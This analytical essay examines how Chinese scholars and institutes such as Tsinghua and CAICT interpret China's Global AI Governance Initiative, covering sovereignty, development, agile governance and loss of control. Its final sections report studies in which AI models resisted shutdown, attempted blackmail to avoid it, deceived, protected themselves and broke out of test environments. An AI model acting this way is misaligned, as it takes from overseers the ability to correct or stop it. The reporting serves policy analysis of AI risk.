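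Zhang Dongdong writes that American technology restrictions and rivalry with China could split the world into two technical systems, forcing other countries to choose between Chinese and American platforms and standards. Alliances based on ideology would then, in Zhang's view, make it harder to agree on common values. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's Approach and Strategic Practices in Advancing Global AI Security Governance"), add that closed alliances on technical standards leave developing countries to accept rules they had no part in writing.

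Lu's list includes groups that do very different things. No country opens a defence pact to its rivals, and a pact like AUKUS doesn't write civilian AI rules for other countries. A bilateral council excludes third countries by definition. China also works through groups with limited membership, such as the BRICS AI study group and development centre that Lang lists, so limited membership can't be the fault in itself.

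The argument is stronger when a small group's rules spread to other countries. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20, which includes China, drew on them for its own principles the same year. Chinese scholars could cite this as proof that rich countries draft the rules first, but Western officials could reply that China accepted the G20 principles.

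The scholars also don't object to everything the West organises. Britain invited China to its 2023 AI Safety Summit, and China joined the resulting Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Li cites China's attendance as a sign of openness, and Zhang Dongdong says the declaration reached an unprecedented degree of consensus. They seem to object mainly to China's exclusion and to accept a Western-led forum if China can take part.

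### Fairness and the problem of verification

Quan Yan argues that AI's developers and owners keep the profits while society as a whole bears much of the harm and risk. Quan therefore wants governance to address how profits are distributed. None of the Initiative's eleven proposals does this, though the seventh, on bias, and the eleventh, on the AI divide, come closest.

Quan proposes transparency as the remedy, arguing that countries will trust each other's AI only if they have tools to verify it, including ways to examine algorithms and hardware and to check how regulators assess them. Without these, Quan says, governance will remain superficial. Quan also wants a common charter or convention, with shared technical data and expertise as incentives to join, but argues that it would mean little if most of the world had no part in writing it. Before that, Quan suggests, countries could agree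 on standards for particular uses such as lethal autonomous weapons, health care and transport.

This goes well beyond the Initiative, which asks developers to make AI auditable and traceable but doesn't let one country check another's. Quan doesn't discuss the obvious difficulty with sovereignty. Verifying an agreement about advanced AI could require foreign inspectors in a country's data centres, and governments that insist on exclusive control of their digital systems are unlikely to welcome them. Of the five pieces, Quan's is the most useful on how an agreement could work, but it wrongly says that the United States signed the Asilomar AI Principles. The principles came from a 2017 conference organised by a non-profit, and the signatories were mainly individual researchers.

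### Sovereignty as a bottom line and a precondition

Fei Yanying and Zhao Kai say that respect for other countries' sovereignty is the bottom line in developing AI. They fit the Initiative to "seven kinds of thinking", and their seven examples match a standard Party list that ends with "bottom-line thinking", so they needed to name a bottom line. Their choice of sovereignty is still informative, because they could have chosen safety, as Ambassador Zhang had.

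Fei and Zhao Kai favour moderate domestic regulation. They say that the Initiative combines agile governance with "moderate constraint" (适度约束), which avoids both the damage that heavy regulation does to innovation and the disorder that weak regulation allows. The text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for agile governance but does not mention moderate constraint, so they seem to have read their own preference into it.

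Liu and Xu, who teach and study Marxism at the Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, give sovereignty a larger role. They take the Initiative's phrase about common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security and use each adjective to answer a different question about AI.

| Kind of security | Question it answers | Liu and Xu's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Whose security? | Every country's, with responsibilities that vary by capacity |
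| Comprehensive | Security of what? | Digital sovereignty, data, algorithms and computing power |
| Cooperative | By what means? | Dialogue and multilateral bodies, with the UN at the core |
| Sustainable | What makes it last? | Development, including aid to poorer countries |

Liu and Xu's article bases its account of AI security mainly on sovereignty and development. They call digital sovereignty the fundamental precondition of AI security, and define it as a state's supreme and exclusive political power over everything digital in its jurisdiction. They call development the foundation of security, and security the condition of development. Sovereignty is the only one of the three aims that they don't make dependent on another, so it probably comes first. Their definition of sovereignty is also much stronger than the capacity-based account Guo Jiakun gave a year later.

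Liu and Xu's evidence is a list of Chinese policies and projects. It includes China's total computing power in 2022, second in the world at 302 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), and a supercomputing centre that China gave to Zimbabwe. The list shows that China has built and donated a good deal, but not that anyone is safer as a result. To show that, Liu and Xu would need something like incident rates before and after. The Zimbabwe centre is mainly a development project, and it counts as a contribution to security only if one already accepts that development produces security.

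Cai Cuihong (2025) of Fudan University brings sovereignty into the official formula on development and security. The summary of *全球人工智能治理:概况、关键挑战与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance: Overview, Key Challenges and China's Approach") gives security equal weight with the *right* to development (发展权), which also makes development a claim against any country that obstructs it.

### How scholars disagree without criticising

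None of these scholars says that any proposal in the Initiative is wrong. The format of the five website pieces discouraged such criticism. The same editor, Li Xiang, compiled the pieces by Lang, Li and Quan. Quan was asked what the Initiative meant for digital equality, which assumes that it meant something and partly explains why Quan talked about fairness. Research funding may have a similar effect. Zhang Dongdong's article was supported by an Education Ministry grant for a project on American strategic narratives about AI and China's response, so it's no surprise that Zhang's criticism is aimed abroad.

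The scholars also use similar wording. Lu wrote in January 2024 that the Initiative corrects the Western-led approach to AI governance and offers a practical plan for implementing the existing consensus. Zhang Dongdong later wrote nearly the same sentence about Xi's three programmes, so agreement on such points is weak evidence that scholars reached these views independently.

The scholars' differences are better evidence of their own views than their agreements are, because no official formula required them to differ. Lang treats risk prevention as the Initiative's purpose, while Fei and Zhao Kai treat sovereignty as a limit on it. These readings would lead to different decisions about foreign inspection of a dangerous model. The differences have not stopped their institutions from cooperating, and both Lang's institute and Li's launched the 2024 joint report with the Shanghai Academy of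 Social Sciences.

When the scholars find the Initiative incomplete, they tend to add to it and present the addition as explanation. Quan adds profits and a binding convention, and Li adds a more detailed breakdown of risks. Fei and Zhao Kai describe the Initiative as an important step to increase China's influence over how the world discusses AI, a motive that official accounts usually leave out.

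## How Tsinghua, CAICT and joint research reports develop it

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, is closer to policy than most scholars who interpret the Initiative. In *Agile Governance*, a Sinica podcast interview from summer 2026, Kuo calls him one of the architects of agile governance in Chinese policymaking. Xue spends little time on the Initiative's wording and focuses more on which rules and institutions would achieve its aims.

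### Xue Lan on loss of control

At the end of July 2026 the People's Daily published an interview with Xue, which the newsletter Pekingnology (2026) translated. Xue sorted AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and systemic effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear, while systemic effects were only starting because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

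Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. It distinguishes a system that stops working as intended from one that people can no longer manage. A delivery robot that drives into a wall has malfunctioned, but somebody can still switch it off. Xue is mainly worried about systems that people can't manage. His example is AI that keeps improving itself without engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become, and he said this stage "must be avoided".

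Xue also said that humanity must keep ultimate control over AI systems, and that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, he explained the danger of self-improvement but didn't answer the question. Even so, he went further than the Foreign Ministry, whose spokesperson avoided the subject of a slowdown six weeks later.

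### Agile governance as a way to reconcile the aims

Xue told Kuo that ordinary rule-making is slow because it is thorough. Officials review the evidence, try to leave no gaps, consult experts and stakeholders, and follow due process. By the time they finish, the technology has changed. Under agile governance, regulators are supposed to move quickly, accept that their rules can't be comprehensive or fully accurate, and stop treating companies as adversaries.

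In principle this eases the conflict between development and security by making regulatory mistakes easier to correct. Regulators writing a permanent law may forbid too much and hold back useful products, or wait for evidence while harm spreads. If they can easily change a rule, they can start with a modest one and adjust it. Xue and Chen (2026), in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, recommend regulatory sandboxes, pilot projects and rules that vary with the use and level of risk. They say China has avoided both over-regulation and a build-up of risk this way. Their example is regulators' quick response to privacy leaks and excessive data collection, but they offer no measure of how well it worked.

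Agile governance depends on mistakes being reversible. A regulator can fix a bad labelling rule the following year, but may have no second chance after losing control of a self-improving system. Xue seems to recognise this, since he told the People's Daily that advance preparation is essential and that past experience can't solve new problems. Regulators can't use agile governance alone to decide which risks need a firm limit from the start.

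Treating companies as partners also has a drawback, because regulators then depend on information from firms that benefit from lighter rules. Fast-changing rules can unsettle investors, too. Kuo's interview discusses whether China's 2021 crackdown on technology companies was a failure of the model or a different kind of agility.

### Governance as a supply of public goods

Xue and Chen argue in an article published on the People's Daily's theory page on 20 August 2026 that China should lead global AI governance by supplying four kinds of international public goods. Chen Ying works at a research centre for Xi Jinping Thought at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

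| Kind | What it supplies | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Ways to prevent risk without stifling innovation | Agile regulation |
| Technology | Open-source models | Over 10 billion downloads of Chinese models |
| Institutions | A place for states to coordinate policies and rules | World AI Cooperation Organization |
| Capacity | Training and technical help | 5,000 training places over five years |

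Each part of the article starts with a quotation from Xi's July speech, but Xue and Chen put risk first, whereas Xi began with openness and innovation. Because they otherwise follow the speech so closely, the change in order is probably deliberate.

In economics, a public good is something that everyone can use and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Open-source models come close to meeting this definition, although a low-income country may lack the computers to run Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Chinese model that Xue and Chen single out. A place on a training course is ordinary aid, because only one person can take it.

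Safety fits the definition of a public good best, because if no laboratory loses control of a dangerous system, every country benefits, including those that did nothing to prevent it. Xue and Chen call AI security, reliability and control vital public goods, and they want countries to share risk monitoring and emergency response. They add that systems built on similar foundation models could fail together. They don't discuss the usual problem with public goods, which is that each country, China as much as the United States, is tempted to leave precautions to others.

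### The UN and China's own interests

Xue rejects some observers' concern that the World AI Cooperation Organization will displace the UN, calling it a complete misconception. He says the UN's 193 members give it legitimacy and the power to bring countries together, and that a country that ignores its measures faces moral condemnation. The new organisation, he says, would turn agreed ideas into action.

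This division of labour is plausible for training and technical projects. It is less clear for rules, because Xue and Chen also want the new organisation to help states coordinate them. The UN already has a forum for that, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it set up in August 2025 along with a scientific panel. An organisation with far fewer members could therefore complement the UN on training and technical projects but compete with it on rules.

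Another objection is that the Initiative serves China's own interests. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, wrote soon after the launch that support for developing countries could bring China economic benefits and strengthen its leadership among them. Xue largely accepts that China could benefit economically, but answers that "the benefits flow both ways". Chinese companies could install AI systems and build infrastructure abroad on market terms, while their partners gain access to AI and may invent uses that Chinese companies can learn from.

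When a trade helps both sides, the supplier's self-interest matters less than whether the partner can later manage without that supplier. Xue says that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop large models, which would leave most partners adapting somebody else's. CGAIG, a Fudan University centre that has Xue on its international advisory board, argued in a July 2026 report that cooperation should not create new technological dependence, and that equipment purchases, platform access and short training courses are not enough. It called for local computing power, models for less widely used languages, and tools for safety evaluation. China's pledge of training places would not meet that standard on its own.

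Xue doesn't deny the diplomatic interest either. He expects little from the United States in this area and says this makes Chinese leadership more important. As early as November 2023, according to SESEC, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration proposed using the Initiative to guide technical standards, making it a key part of international exchanges, and organising research and discussion about it. Some of the research on the Initiative may therefore exist because officials asked for it, which is a reason to give its praise less weight.

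### A foundation for later plans

Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads, sees the Initiative as the "normative foundation" of a larger programme in *China's vision for global AI governance*, a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN (Xiao, 2026). In Xiao's account, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 adds practical cooperation in areas such as standards and training, and a separate initiative on "AI+" cooperation puts development at the centre.

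Xiao says governance should not force countries to choose between security and development, but the commentary leans towards development. Xiao argues that uses such as health care and farming are often more immediate for the Global South than debates about frontier models. Xiao also departs from the usual Chinese account of sovereignty by listing data localisation, the requirement to keep data inside a country, alongside chip export controls as a source of new divides. China itself has such requirements, and governments often defend them as a matter of sovereignty.

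Xiao was earlier one of two reviewers of a draft report by Tsinghua and Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Gu Dengchen, Liu Ming, Sheng Shuyang and colleagues (2024), in *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and China's approach"), issued the draft for comment, probably in the second half of 2024, as the latest event it mentions is from that July. They cite the Initiative for fairness, the AI divide and human welfare, and make more specific proposals of their own:

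- A scientific panel on AI, built on the UN's existing advisory body and modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.
- Shared platforms for computing power, data, open-source software, model evaluation and warnings about risks.
- Talks on cross-border data flows and on accepting each other's test results.

The draft also ranks priorities more clearly than the other texts. Gu and colleagues say that "governance for development" is becoming an international consensus, and conclude that not developing is the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk (不发展是最大的不安全和最大的风险). They reason that unknown risks come from development and that only development can solve them.

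This holds for many ordinary faults, such as invented facts, which better technology can reduce. The argument is weak for loss of control, because development also produces the systems people might lose control of. Gu and colleagues themselves warn that connecting poorly understood models to cars and robots could be catastrophic. Their conclusion is easier to defend if *anquan* here means a state's security. They describe China as behind the United States in talent, algorithms, models, data and computing power, and a country that stays behind may well feel insecure.

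Alibaba also has a commercial stake in the argument. Two of the four authors work there, and the draft promotes the company's models and cloud services while warning against premature regulation.

### Fifteen institutes put sovereignty first

In November 2024, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences launched a joint report with CICIR, CAICT and twelve other institutions. The report mentions the Initiative by name only briefly, but its recommendations reuse much of the Initiative's content in a different order. Their first principle is respect for national sovereignty, followed by balancing development and security, and then equality and inclusiveness.

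Sovereignty also comes first among the report's "ten key issues". The others are:

- social change and sustainable development
- innovation and industry
- human–machine emotions and bioethics
- false or harmful content
- the security of models and algorithms
- data and privacy
- product liability
- intellectual property
- the AI divide

The institutes define sovereignty broadly, keeping the duty to respect a receiving country's laws and also counting dependence on foreign technology and supply chains as a threat to sovereignty. CICIR's name on the report is therefore evidence that it emphasizes sovereignty more than Li Yan's individual reading suggests, though a text acceptable to all fifteen institutions may not show any one institution's top priority.

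The institutes give severe risks little space. They mention AI's dangers in chemistry, biology and nuclear energy in one phrase, alongside electricity use and unemployment, and bring up loss of control only when discussing ethics rules. They exclude military AI because it has a separate international process. They also asked major powers to set up emergency contacts on AI, which China and the United States later agreed to do in 2026.

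### CAICT treats safety as a condition for industry

CAICT does not appear to have published a study of the Initiative itself, but it uses it in reports on other subjects. *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI risk governance report"; CAICT, 2024) opens with the Initiative's call to prevent risks and make AI more secure, reliable, controllable and fair. Its preface does not mention the Initiative's proposals on sovereignty or equal rights.

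CAICT's safety report of 24 November 2025 ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the report covers models that resist alignment (training meant to make them follow human intentions) and AI that becomes self-aware. The summary doesn't mention any use of the Initiative. CAICT gives loss of control of highly general AI "medium-low priority" because it would be very severe but seems unlikely to happen soon, and recommends long-term monitoring. In July 2026, Xue said that such risks had already begun to emerge.

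CAICT's ranking makes sense for deciding what a company should fix this month, but it is a poor guide to preparing for a catastrophe. Because it lowers a risk's priority when the technology is immature, preparation may start only when the technology is nearly ready.

The same report gives results for 15 open-source coding models, all Chinese. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, and notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. These results complicate Xue and Chen's case for open source, because criminals can also download the models.

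In another report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* ("AI safety governance research report"), published in January, CAICT (2026) cites the Initiative for risk-level testing, agile governance and management by category, together with international and American standards. It then says developers find such abstract requirements hard to put into practice. This is mild criticism, but few Chinese sources come as close to naming a weakness in the Initiative.

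The January report lists risks including poisoned training data, invented facts, vulnerable AI agents, emotional dependence, discrimination and misinformation. CAICT wants a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel" and says industry can't develop sustainably without it. The report treats development as the purpose and safety as a condition for it, and sovereignty has almost no role.

### Severe risks in research and official texts

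Only some of the research reports go further than official texts on severe risks. The 2024 joint report covered these risks no more fully than TC260's Framework, which had included AI escaping human control two months earlier. By contrast, the Tsinghua and Alibaba draft called preventing loss of control and misuse the most central international issue, while the People's Daily was presenting the Initiative mainly as a matter of development.

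In November 2025, CAICT said more about loss of control than the Initiative, which China resubmitted to a UN panel that month. The Initiative asks developers to keep AI under human control but doesn't describe how they might lose it. However, CAICT's safety report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, according to AI Safety in China. Three days later, an official white paper on arms control warned that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals were "increasingly prominent".

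A World Internet Conference expert group went further than either, discussing threats to human survival and proposing emergency rules for suspending dangerous experiments and halting model deployment. A Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher jointly led its report, which had about 40 contributors. The Cyberspace Administration organises the conference, yet the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

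CAICT was early to cite experimental evidence. In January 2026 it described an American experiment in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite being told to allow it. It also cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84 per cent of runs. TC260 cited similar behaviour in its Framework eight months later. Xue and Chen described deception and self-protection in August, but said they appeared mainly in simulations. Within a month, TC260 cited models that had broken out of a test environment into real systems.

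CAICT's examples of shutdown resistance and blackmail come from American models, which makes it hard to tell how Chinese models would behave in the same tests. Its own safety benchmark covered a model's "appeal for power" in April 2024, but an update a year later reported only on models' tendency to invent facts, as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out. CAICT has since added a category for frontier risks, but the January report gives no results for it.
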